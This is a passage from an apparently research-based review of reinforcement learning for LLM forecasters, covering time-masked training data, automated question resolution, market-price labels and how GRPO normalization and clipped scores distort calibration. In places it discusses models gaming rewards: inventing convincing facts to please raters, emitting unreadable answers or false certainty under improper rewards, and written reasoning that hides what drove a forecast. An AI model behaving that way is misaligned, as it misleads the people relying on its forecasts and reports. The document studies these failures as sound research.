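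It is harder to say how often raters would catch the errors above. The tournament raters gave low marks to rationales that relied on gut feeling or oversimplified, which helps explain why their ratings were most informative at the bottom of the scale. But none of the sixty markers covers invented evidence. Raters also favored rationales based on facts, a trait that correlated with ratings at .64, slightly more than length did. A model that made up convincing facts would benefit from that preference unless someone checked them.

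A quick opinion on the quality of a rationale no longer requires a person. GPT-4o scored all 55,463 rationales in the main tournament sample for about $400, less than a cent each. Human raters are more likely to be worth their cost if they open the sources a model cites and compare its argument with the resolution criteria, though this checking takes time and money.

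## Getting outcomes in time to train on them

Outcome-based rewards need no raters, but they arrive late. A question about an event a year away gives one reward after a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The waits add up because each training step changes the model that answers the next batch. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on 5,120 questions in batches of 32, for a total of 160 steps. If every batch had to wait a year for its outcomes, training would take 160 years. The developers could ask all 5,120 questions at once and wait only one year, but every reward would then be for an answer from the untrained model.

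### Training on the past

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on events that have already happened and showing the model only information from before the forecast date. This method is called temporal masking. For example, a developer in December 2026 could show a model the news up to March 1, 2026, and ask whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. The developer already knows the answer, so they can compute the reward immediately.

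Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs froze a news archive at a chosen date and generated yes/no questions from the articles published by then. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved the questions using later news, and the researchers discarded any question it could not resolve with high confidence. Every remaining question had an answer before training began, so the 160 training steps could run without a pause. The resolver was not given the forecasts and did not change during training, so the forecaster could not earn rewards by writing persuasively, as a chatbot can with a human rater.

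The mask hides articles, although some with wrong dates can leak through. It doesn't remove what the model memorized in its original training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model doesn't need to search or reason if it already knows how an event turned out. The events must therefore happen after the model's knowledge cutoff, which is when its training data end.

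This requirement keeps horizons short. Suppose a model's knowledge ends twelve months ago. One-month questions can start on any day in the first eleven of those months, nine-month questions only in the first three, and two-year questions don't fit. The horizons in *Future-as-Label* ranged from days to several weeks. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes about 10,000 generated questions from a longer window, August 2024 to December 2025. Stock prices allow somewhat longer horizons because nobody has to write or resolve a question about them. The training set in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) contains 3,807 tasks with horizons of up to 126 trading days, or about six months. Only 365 of those tasks have the longest horizon, compared with 604 at ten days.

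An older model has a longer window than a newer one, but it is usually a weaker forecaster and knows less about recent events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that stated cutoffs can be off by a few months, and they recommend using the model's release date as a strict limit. A developer who follows that advice with a model released last month has about one month of events to train on.

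A short window also covers only one period of history. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then fails in a downturn. They propose adding older events whose outcomes models have memorized poorly, such as which of two quantities turned out larger, and invented events that contradict what the model has memorized. Both would encourage the model to use the evidence it is given.

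### Writing and resolving questions automatically

A short window requires many questions, and people write them slowly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the company FutureSearch built a system in which language models with web access do most of the work of writing and resolving questions. They designed it to test forecasters, but Mantic used a similar pipeline to generate its training questions.

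The system starts from a "seed", such as a news article or a company's revenue forecast. One agent reads the seed, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Without the search, the models tended to write questions about events that could no longer happen, such as whether a space mission already postponed to 2026 would fly in 2025. Another agent adds precise resolution criteria. Separate agents then check whether good judgment helps in answering the question, whether its wording is ambiguous and whether an AI resolver will be able to find the answer. A question must get the top mark on all three checks. Finally, the system removes duplicates.

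In autumn 2025, the system wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 seeds, and 1,499 of them were kept. All of these were due to resolve by December 31, about three months later. Professional forecasters reviewed a sample and accepted about three quarters of the questions in it. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% too flawed to resolve properly.

Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have had no answer. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

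An error rate of this size distorts most forecasts only a little, but it distorts forecasts of rare events more. If a resolver reverses 2% of answers at random, an event with a true probability of 70% appears to happen 69.2% of the time, and a model trained on those answers would learn to report that figure. An event with a true probability of 1% would appear to happen almost 3% of the time.

The real errors are also partly systematic. Bosse and colleagues found that resolvers struggle to confirm that something obscure did not happen and to use databases that require filling in a search form. For example, the Gemini agents had to determine whether the US Treasury had added at least five names linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. They found no news of it and wrongly took that as evidence that it hadn't happened. A forecaster trained on such answers would learn to underestimate the probability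 of events that the press doesn't cover.

### Scoring one event several times

A developer can also get more training out of each resolved event. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most of them on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. For each date, it could search only the news available by then. After the model made its forecast, the software scored it against the eventual outcome.

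Suppose the evidence in February gives the Anthropic designation a 20% chance, and new reports in April raise that to 60%. The question later resolves Yes, so a February forecast of 20% scores poorly even though it matched the evidence. The reward is still proper, because about 20% of events with February-like evidence resolve Yes, as do about 60% of those with April-like evidence. The model therefore gets its best average score by forecasting the probability that the evidence supports on each date.

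To measure the benefit, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same events with only one date per event. Both copies had the same number of rollouts and updates per step, and the multi-date copy forecast more accurately on both test sets.

However, the 3,965 tasks contain only 1,028 outcomes. A surprising outcome distorts the rewards on all of that event's dates in the same direction, so the model learns less from four forecasts of one event than from forecasts of four separate events. The method also doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner.

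### Waiting for real outcomes

Live training means waiting for outcomes, but the wait is kept as short as possible. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models up to 500 new questions at 8 p.m. each day. Most training questions came from a pool of 72 websites. All were questions with answers due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The models searched the web and gave their forecasts, and the software stored the rollouts. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the software looked up the outcomes, computed the Brier rewards and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training.

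Tomorrow's outcome isn't on the internet yet, so live training needs no mask, and the model can practice on the same live web that it will use later. The knowledge cutoff isn't a problem either, so developers can use the newest model.

The weak point is the deadline for looking up answers. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no answer available by the deadline, because a website published late or because organizers had postponed or canceled the event. The researchers discarded these questions after one attempt, which may bias the remaining data. If postponed events drop out of the training data, the model has few chances to learn how often events are postponed. For a separate daily benchmark, Han and colleagues waited two days before looking up answers, which increased the share of questions they could resolve.

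In principle, the same system could handle questions that take longer to resolve. A developer who asked 500 one-year questions every day would also receive rewards every day after the first year. But each reward would be for an answer from a year-old version of the model, which may reason quite differently from the current one. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

### Training on a later price

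A developer who can't wait for the outcome can use a proxy label, such as a later price on a prediction market. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Let m be the price some time after the forecast, written as a probability, and let the reward be −(r − m)². The price will depend on news that comes out after the forecast, so it varies among questions on which the model has the same information. If m̄ is the average price over those questions, the expected reward is −(r − m̄)² − Var(m), which has the same form as the average human rating given earlier and is highest at r = m̄. If the later price is right on average, then m̄ = p, and the best report is the true probability, as it is when the reward uses the outcome.

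The price is also less noisy than the outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and next month's price is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the news. The price then has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, more than five times as much, because it also reflects the news that comes out between next month and the resolution date. Less noise makes it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. A forecaster who reports 0.7 stands out from one who reports 0.9 after 16 questions with these prices, compared with a little over 80 with outcomes.

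With this reward, the model learns any bias in the price. If the price in this example averages 0.75, the model learns to report 0.75, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to its expected Brier loss. More training data won't correct this. Even when prices are right on average across the whole market, they may be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, and the model will learn both errors.

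The choice between prices and outcomes therefore depends on how much data a developer has. If the developer estimates the probability in this example by averaging over N similar events, the expected squared error is 0.21/N with outcomes and 0.0025 + 0.04/N with the biased prices. Prices give the smaller error when there are fewer than 68 events, and outcomes do when there are more. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by simulating an event with one piece of news between the question and the outcome. They recommend prices for types of event with few precedents and outcomes for those with many. In some of their simulations, a later price was a better label than either the outcome or the price on the day of the question.

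A model trained to match today's market price can at best learn to agree with the market. A later price includes news that the market didn't have on the day of the forecast, so a model that anticipates this news can earn a better reward than it would by repeating today's price.

Before language models were used for forecasting, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) showed in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* how to score forecasts immediately when a suitable proxy is available. Using data from a large geopolitical tournament, they found their method competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

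Training targets can also combine prices and outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that forecasts whether announced mergers will succeed. Its targets blend the outcome with the market-implied probability seven days after the forecast. The market's weight is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears its end. At the initial weight, a bias of 0.05 in the price becomes a bias of 0.015 in the target. The blend still needs the outcome, so it can't shorten the delay, but it keeps the model from forecasting an uncertain deal as if it were certain.

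### One practitioner's experience with both

Levy's Oxford master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), tested prices and outcomes as separate training signals. The price experiments used the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions on Polymarket, with the price on the day of the forecast as the label. After training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This comparison doesn't measure how accurately the models predicted events.

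The outcome experiments used resolved questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. These models ended up answering 50% to every question.

A simulation suggested that noise was the cause. Levy took school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and rewarded some models for getting close to the answer. For other models, the answer set the percent chance that a coin would land heads, and the reward depended on how it landed. After 512 problems, models trained on the answers were right about 75% of the time, and models trained on coin flips about 65% of the time. Models rewarded only for using the correct format reached about 67.5%, so training on coin flips was slightly worse on average than rewarding format alone.

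These results probably understate how well training on outcomes can work. In a note added in October 2026, Levy writes that the training software used a version of GRPO that can distort calibration, and that this weakened the outcome-based results. The price and outcome experiments also used different questions and information sources. Levy later succeeded in training on outcomes with a larger model and a wide set of date-restricted search tools. Training on prices had brought quick gains on heavily traded questions, but these carried over poorly to other questions, perhaps because the model had learned to look for other people's forecasts online.

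### Why early answers mislead

Training on whichever questions have resolved so far, rather than waiting for the rest, can bias a model toward Yes. Suppose that in January someone writes 100 questions asking whether various events will happen by the end of December. Thirty of the events will happen, 15 of them by the end of June. None of the questions can resolve No before the end of the year, because the event could still happen. At the end of June, all 15 resolved questions therefore have the answer Yes, and a model trained on them would learn to answer 100%.

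The table shows what the developer could do instead.

| Training data at the end of June | Questions | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions only | 15 | 100% |
| All questions, counting unresolved ones as No | 100 | 15% |
| All questions, with an unbiased market price for unresolved ones | 100 | 30% |
| All questions, reworded to ask about the end of June | 100 | 15% |

Counting unresolved questions as No gives 15%, which is too low for a December deadline. Rewording the questions to have a June deadline also gives 15%, which is the correct frequency for June. Of the 85 unresolved events, 15 will still happen by December, so unbiased market prices for them average 17.6%. Averaging those prices with the 15 questions that already resolved Yes gives 30%, the correct frequency for December.

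The bias is harder to notice when the training set mixes deadlines. Suppose the developer also has 100 questions with a May deadline, 30 of which resolved Yes. Adding the 15 early answers, all Yes, gives 115 resolved questions, 39% of them Yes. That figure looks normal, but the model will learn that events with distant deadlines always happen. Other kinds of question have the opposite bias. For example, "Will the prime minister stay in office all year?" can resolve No at any time but can't resolve Yes until the year ends.

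Published datasets contain the same flaw. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early and so gave away the answer. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, and anyone who knew it had already resolved could tell that the answer was Yes. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by now. In the example above, this rule would exclude all 100 December questions until the year was over.

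### From short questions to long ones

None of these methods provides many outcomes for questions that take years to resolve. A later market price comes closest, but few markets run that long, and traders have little reason to tie up money for years to correct a small pricing error. A developer who wants long-range forecasts therefore has to rely largely on skills the model learned from questions that resolve quickly.

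Some of those skills should carry over, such as reading resolution criteria carefully, looking for comparable past cases and judging the reliability of a source, which are useful at any horizon. Other lessons from short-term questions may mislead a model on longer ones. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would follow through within three months almost always resolved No. A model could get good rewards by learning that institutions are slow. If it applied the same rule to a ten-year question, it might give a low probability to something that had ample time to happen.

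Research on models that predict how a physical or mathematical system changes over time gives a further reason for doubt. In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) proved that training on long horizons generalizes well to short-term forecasts, whereas training on short horizons gives worse long-term predictions. They also proved that training gets harder as the horizon grows. The comparison with language models is loose, since the models in the paper predict a system's next state from its current state and don't read news or reason about it.

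*ALPHABET* reports more encouraging results by horizon. Multi-date training beat single-date training by 0.072 in Brier score on forecasts made more than 14 days before the market settled. The gain was 0.051 at 7 to 14 days, 0.035 at 3 to 7 days and 0.017 within three days. This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so on a yes/no question it is twice the usual one. These results show that training on outcomes can help with forecasts made relatively early, when there is the least evidence. But the model was trained at a range of horizons, and "more than 14 days" is still far from several years. Ye and colleagues did not test transfer directly by training a model only on short questions and evaluating it on long ones.

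If skill doesn't carry over, the alternative is to judge how a forecast was made. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, an organization that was developing an AI research assistant, proposed breaking a task into steps that people can understand and supervising each step, instead of rewarding only the final result. They argued that this would make machine learning useful for tasks without available outcomes, such as long-range forecasting. They also expected it to be safer, because a system trained only on outcomes may find ways to game the measure.

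UniPat AI has since built a partly similar forecasting system. According to Han and colleagues, it trains on live questions, but its rewards come from a rubric for the forecasting process. They object that this does not directly reward accurate forecasts, which are the purpose of a forecaster.

A commenter on Ought's post objected that human supervision is limited and may be better used to specify outcomes than to improve complicated processes. In forecasting, this would mean writing better resolution criteria and checking the resolvers. That is good advice for questions that resolve within months, but better criteria don't shorten the wait for the outcome of a question about 2040.

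Supervising the process doesn't entirely avoid the problem of transfer either, because someone has to decide which steps count as good reasoning. The score based on automated markers, for example, was fitted to the outcomes of earlier tournament questions. Using such a score to train a model on questions about 2040 assumes that habits which improve forecasts over months also improve them over decades.

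## Turning a score into a model update

A proper scoring rule determines which forecast earns the best average reward, but what the model learns also depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into weight updates. Some algorithms rescale the rewards, so a model can become overconfident even when every reward comes from a strictly proper rule.

### From rewards to advantages

For each question, the model produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G. The algorithm gives each rollout an "advantage", a number that is positive if the rollout did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The update to the weights is proportional to

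Σ Aᵢ · ∇ ln π(rollout i),

where Aᵢ is the advantage, π(rollout i) is the probability that the model writes that text, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A rollout with an advantage of +1 becomes more likely, one with −1 becomes less likely, and one with +0.1 gets a tenth of the push.

GRPO judges each rollout against the rest of its group. In its original form, the advantage is

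Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A common variant leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train models on math problems, where dividing does little harm. A math problem has the same right answer every time, so the division changes how much the problem counts but not which answer gets the best reward. In forecasting, the same evidence can precede either a Yes or a No, and the algorithm may divide by a different number in each case.

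### The smallest example

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the group has two rollouts, one reporting 0.7 and the other 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Yes (70% of the time) | No (30% of the time) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the two rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
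| Advantage of 0.9 without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

In a group of two, the rollouts always have opposite advantages. Without division, the forecast of 0.7 has an expected advantage of +0.02 and the forecast of 0.9 has −0.02, so training favors the correct forecast, 0.7. The gap of 0.04 equals the difference between their expected Brier scores.

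With division, the better rollout always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The overconfident forecast wins 70% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training reinforces it. The Brier score is not at fault, since it penalized 0.9 four times as heavily for a No as it rewarded it for a Yes. The algorithm threw that ratio away and kept only the information about which forecast scored better. (Dividing every advantage in the whole training run by the same constant would be harmless, because it would preserve the ratio.)

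The same thing happens with any pair of forecasts. The higher one scores better if the event happens, so its expected advantage is 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. A model trained on groups of two would drift toward 100% on every event it rated more likely than not.

More data would only make the model's error more consistent. With division, the average advantage is 0.9 and reaches twice its standard error after about 21 questions. Without division, the average advantage is 0.7 and takes a little over 80 questions to do so.

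### Larger groups

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out what division does in larger groups. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the question resolves Yes, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it resolves No. The expected advantage of a forecast r is then approximately

p · (S(r, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (S(r, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀.

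Without the two standard deviations, this would be the true advantage. With them, the algorithm weights a Yes by p/σ₁ instead of p, and a No by (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of 1 − p. Once most of the forecasts are above one half, the rewards vary more after a No than after a Yes, so dividing by the larger σ₀ weakens the penalty that should limit overconfidence.

The size of the error is easy to calculate when all the rollouts are close to some forecast m. For any smooth, strictly proper rule, σ₁/σ₀ is then about (1 − m)/m. If ε is negligible, the update pushes the model toward a false target t, where

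t / (1 − t) = p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − m).

The odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model already reports 0.7, the target odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which is a probability of 0.84. Once the model reports 0.84, the target moves to 0.93. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the model's current forecast counted as new evidence at every step. The target is the same for the Brier, log and spherical scores, so switching to another proper rule would not fix the problem.

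### Two tests of the same scoring rule

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly chosen probability of Yes. Their model only picked one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category, so bad reasoning or missing evidence could not explain any errors. GRPO with division drove the forecasts to 99% in categories where Yes was more likely and to 1% in the others.

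They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of real laboratory experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell. All the training runs in the table used the log score as the reward.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
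| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other rollouts, and PPO compares it with the prediction of an additional trained model. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. The scoring rule was the same in every row, so it can't have caused the difference in calibration.

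A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because moving a forecast from 70% to 99% leaves it on the same side of 50%. Discrimination did get worse, since a model that forecasts 99% for everything likely can't distinguish a 60% event from a 95% one.

GRPO with division ended at 0.292, which is worse than a careful developer would accept. The reward on held-out questions began to fall early in the run, a warning to anyone monitoring it, but the researchers kept training to see where the forecasts would settle.

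### More than two possible outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, given the evidence, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the scores if k happens. In a large group, GRPO with division pushes the model toward a target proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε).

This equals the true distribution only if all the standard deviations are equal. Otherwise the forecast may become too extreme, too flat or tilted toward the wrong outcome.

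Suppose outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Half the rollouts forecast 55%, 25% and 20%, and the other half forecast 45%, 35% and 20%. The forecasts are right on average and differ only on A and B. Their Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 if A happens, 0.12 if B happens and 0.02 if C happens. Dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the scores for that outcome, then rescaling to sum to 100%, gives a target of 33%, 13% and 53%. Training would therefore reinforce an occasional rollout that shifted probability toward C, the least likely outcome, because the other rollouts all gave C the same probability.

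Training with division still produced overconfidence in practice. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without division. When the reward was the log score, the model's Brier score on later events, again summed over all possible answers, was 0.779 with division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with division was worse than no training. The share of questions on which the model's top-rated outcome happened did not differ significantly, and nearly all the damage was to calibration. The pattern was the same when the reward was the Brier score.

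The theory assumes that all the rollouts in a group have the same evidence, which isn't true when each rollout does its own searches. The experiment is therefore a better reason than the theory for leaving out the division. Several forecasting projects already leave it out.

### The noise in one outcome

Removing the division corrects the bias, but the update is still noisy. Every rollout on a question shares the same outcome, so producing 1,600 rollouts instead of 16 gives a better comparison between forecasts but adds no information about the event. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, the update favors low forecasts however many rollouts there are, and only using more questions can average out this noise.

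The simulation in Levy's thesis shows how much luck can affect training. It replaced the known answers to math problems with coin flips of matching probability. In one run, the model trained on coin flips did almost as well as the model trained on the answers. In another, which differed only in how the coins landed, it did little better than a model rewarded just for using the right format. Across repeated runs, the coin-flip model's share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and its average was about four standard deviations below that of the model trained on the answers.

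However, this same division was the flaw that Levy acknowledged in October 2026. If the answer to a problem was 60, the coin landed heads 60% of the time. The division would have pushed the model's answer above 60, which the test counted as wrong. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from noise and how much from the algorithm. Repeating it without the division would separate the two.

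The division is a less convincing explanation for why the models Levy trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything, because it tends to push forecasts toward the extremes. A model trained with a proper score would learn to answer 50% if it couldn't tell the questions apart and about half of them resolved Yes.

### Replacing the outcome with a win rate

*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) studied this noise in American football. At any point in a game, the model had to give the probability that the team with the ball would win. Training on the final result failed because every play in a game has the same result, so each game provides only one outcome to learn from, however many plays it has.

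To address this, they replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of teams in similar past situations that went on to win. Suppose 70 of 100 such teams won, each in a different game. The reward for a forecast r is then −(r − 0.7)². The win rate has a sampling variance of about 0.21/100 = 0.0021, compared with 0.21 for a single result. The data are still all outcomes, and no person has to judge a forecast.

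With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market. Its Brier score matched those of a simple table-based estimate and a much larger frontier model with no special training. The market was slightly more accurate, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the others didn't have.

The tie with the table also shows the method's limits. The win rate is the same for every situation in a group, so training on it doesn't teach the model about differences within the group. If strong and weak teams share a group, the model learns to give both the average. Narrower groups reduce this bias but contain fewer games, which brings back some of the noise, as Xu and colleagues point out. Developers can draw on thousands of past football plays, but they would struggle to find even a handful of cases comparable to the question about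 Anthropic's supply chain designation.

### What the update does to the reasoning

A rollout may contain pages of reasoning, but the update applies a single advantage to every word. Suppose a rollout makes two sound arguments and one absurd one, reports 90%, and the question resolves Yes. All three arguments become more likely to appear in future answers. In principle, absurd arguments become less likely over many questions because they lead to worse forecasts, but this can take a long time when each question provides only one noisy outcome.

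Singh and colleagues report that in the football experiments, training on the final probability made the model's written reasoning incoherent. They tried two ways to prevent this. The simpler one was to have the model give a probability without writing any reasoning. The other was a "gradient mask", which lets the model reason as usual but computes the update only from the words that state the final probability, so the update neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning for the outcome. With the mask, the model kept producing reasoning that led to its forecast.

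A mask prevents the reward from directly teaching the model to reason better, or to research better if the mask also covers the model's searches. Ye and colleagues, who gave credit to everything the model wrote, measured part of what a mask would lose. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to both of those models and to two commercial ones. The trained model's articles improved the four models' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016 compared with the untrained model's articles. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Better research therefore accounted for the smaller part of the improvement, and better reasoning may have accounted for some of the rest.

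Developers can also reward each segment of the model's work separately instead of giving one reward to the whole search. One system from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) does this with a rubric that penalizes changes in probability without supporting evidence. This method depends on the quality of the rubric.

### Explaining the outcome or explaining the forecast

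Xu and colleagues are also concerned that training on single outcomes may encourage rationales that explain what happened instead of weighing the evidence available at the time. The model doesn't see the outcome when it writes, so it can't fit its rationale to the outcome of a new question. But each update makes arguments for the actual outcome more likely, so a model trained on the same question several times can learn which conclusion to argue for. Using each question only once would reduce this risk.

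The evidence for such rationalization is indirect. The football experiments showed incoherent reasoning, which is a different failure from a plausible story built around a known result. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a trained forecaster's written reasoning reflected what influenced its forecasts. When removing a single news article from the prompt had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to match in 23% of cases. When the researchers inserted invented articles, the reasoning left out their influence in only 2.9% of cases.

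They also forced models to answer before reasoning and found that the forecast was largely fixed before the reasoning began. Reasoning still improved accuracy, but only a little. So a rationale may partly be a rationalization of the forecast the model had already settled on, not of the outcome. To find out whether training on outcomes causes this, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training. If the forecast is mostly settled in advance, rewarding every word of the reasoning according to the outcome adds a lot of noise for little benefit, which favors using the mask.

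### Limits on extreme scores

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% when the event happens, and no algorithm can use one. Trainers therefore limit the score, but some limits make it improper. Changing the training algorithm would not correct this, because the fault is in the scoring rule.

In their log-score runs, Ye and colleagues never let the reward fall below ln 0.001, or −6.91, and they prove that this version is not proper. Suppose an event has a 99.95% chance of happening. Forecasts of 99.95% and 100% both get −6.91 if it doesn't happen, but 100% gets a slightly better reward if it does, so the model should claim certainty. The floor only affects forecasts above 99.9% when the event doesn't happen, but claiming certainty is the best report for any event with a probability above about 99.73%.

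The table compares four ways to handle the log score when the true probability is 99.8%.

| Method | Reward for 100% if Yes | Reward for 100% if No | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | −∞ | 99.8% |
| Reward never below ln 0.001 | 0 | −6.91 | 100% |
| Forecast moved into the range 0.1–99.9% before scoring | −0.001 | −6.91 | 99.8% |
| Model may answer only 1–99% | not allowed | not allowed | 99% |

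Moving the forecast into a range before scoring it preserves the right incentive within that range, because a correct claim of certainty no longer gets a perfect reward. Bereket and Leskovec used the last method, which also rewards honest forecasts within its range but doesn't let the model express a probability below 1%.

The effect of a limit also depends on the label. Levy set a minimum reward of −5 but used market prices as labels. If the price is 0.5%, a forecast of 0% always gets −5, so the limit doesn't encourage false certainty. If the labels were outcomes, the same limit would give 0% the highest expected reward for any event with a chance below about 1.8%.

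For most questions, these differences are too small to matter, but for rare disasters, a reward that favors 0% over 0.1% trains the model to treat possible events as impossible. The Brier score is bounded, so it needs no floor.

### Penalties for unreadable answers

The software can't score an answer if it can't find a probability in it, so trainers also have to choose a reward for unreadable answers, and that choice can affect the forecasts. On a yes/no question, an honest, calibrated forecast has an expected Brier reward between −0.25 and 0. If an unreadable answer got 0, the model would do best by giving a readable forecast only when it was certain. If an unreadable answer got −0.2, the model would do better to write nonsense than to forecast an event with a 70% chance, which has an expected reward of −0.21. It would still answer easier questions, so its average score on readable answers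 would overstate its ability.

A reward below −0.25 removes this incentive. Ye and colleagues gave unreadable answers the worst possible score plus an extra penalty. They prove that such penalties don't change which forecast is best, as long as valid answers get no extra penalty and the model can express its best forecast in a valid format. The proof concerns the end point of training and doesn't guarantee that every step improves the forecasts.

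Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, whether it encourages overconfidence can also depend on whether another rollout had a formatting error. If an unreadable rollout with a reward of −1 is added to the earlier pair of 0.7 and 0.9, the standard deviation increases much more after a Yes than after a No, and training now favors 0.7.

Unreadable answers are usually rare after training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), they made up at most 0.27% of forecasts under any reward. Ye and colleagues found 3 among 3,188 forecasts after training with the Brier reward and no division, but 121 with division. In their log-score runs, they found 13 without division and 10 with it. Division may have weakened the format penalty in the Brier runs by enlarging small differences between valid forecasts, but the log-score results don't support this explanation.

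## What training on outcomes does to calibration

Training on outcomes usually makes a language model more accurate and better calibrated, as long as the algorithm doesn't distort the reward. In the published experiments, much of the gain comes from correcting probabilities that were too high or too low overall. A developer can make some of that correction without training the model, so comparing a trained model with an untrained one can overstate the benefit of training.

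### A small model against a prediction market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Each question came with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. Some runs added 100,000 questions generated from news. The reward was the negative Brier score, and the model saw each question only once. The test set contained 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

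| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and, like the modified GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both trained models in the table learned from all 110,000 questions. The ReMax ensemble was significantly more accurate than o1, a much larger model, but the GRPO version's lead of 0.010 over o1 was not statistically significant.

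The ensemble's score reflects both training on outcomes and the benefit of combining seven forecasts. A ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. The market remained well ahead of every model, and its lead of 0.039 over the ensemble was larger than the ensemble's improvement over the untrained model.

The models' forecasts still contained some information that the market price did not reflect. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the ensemble made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. When the price was closer to 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance.

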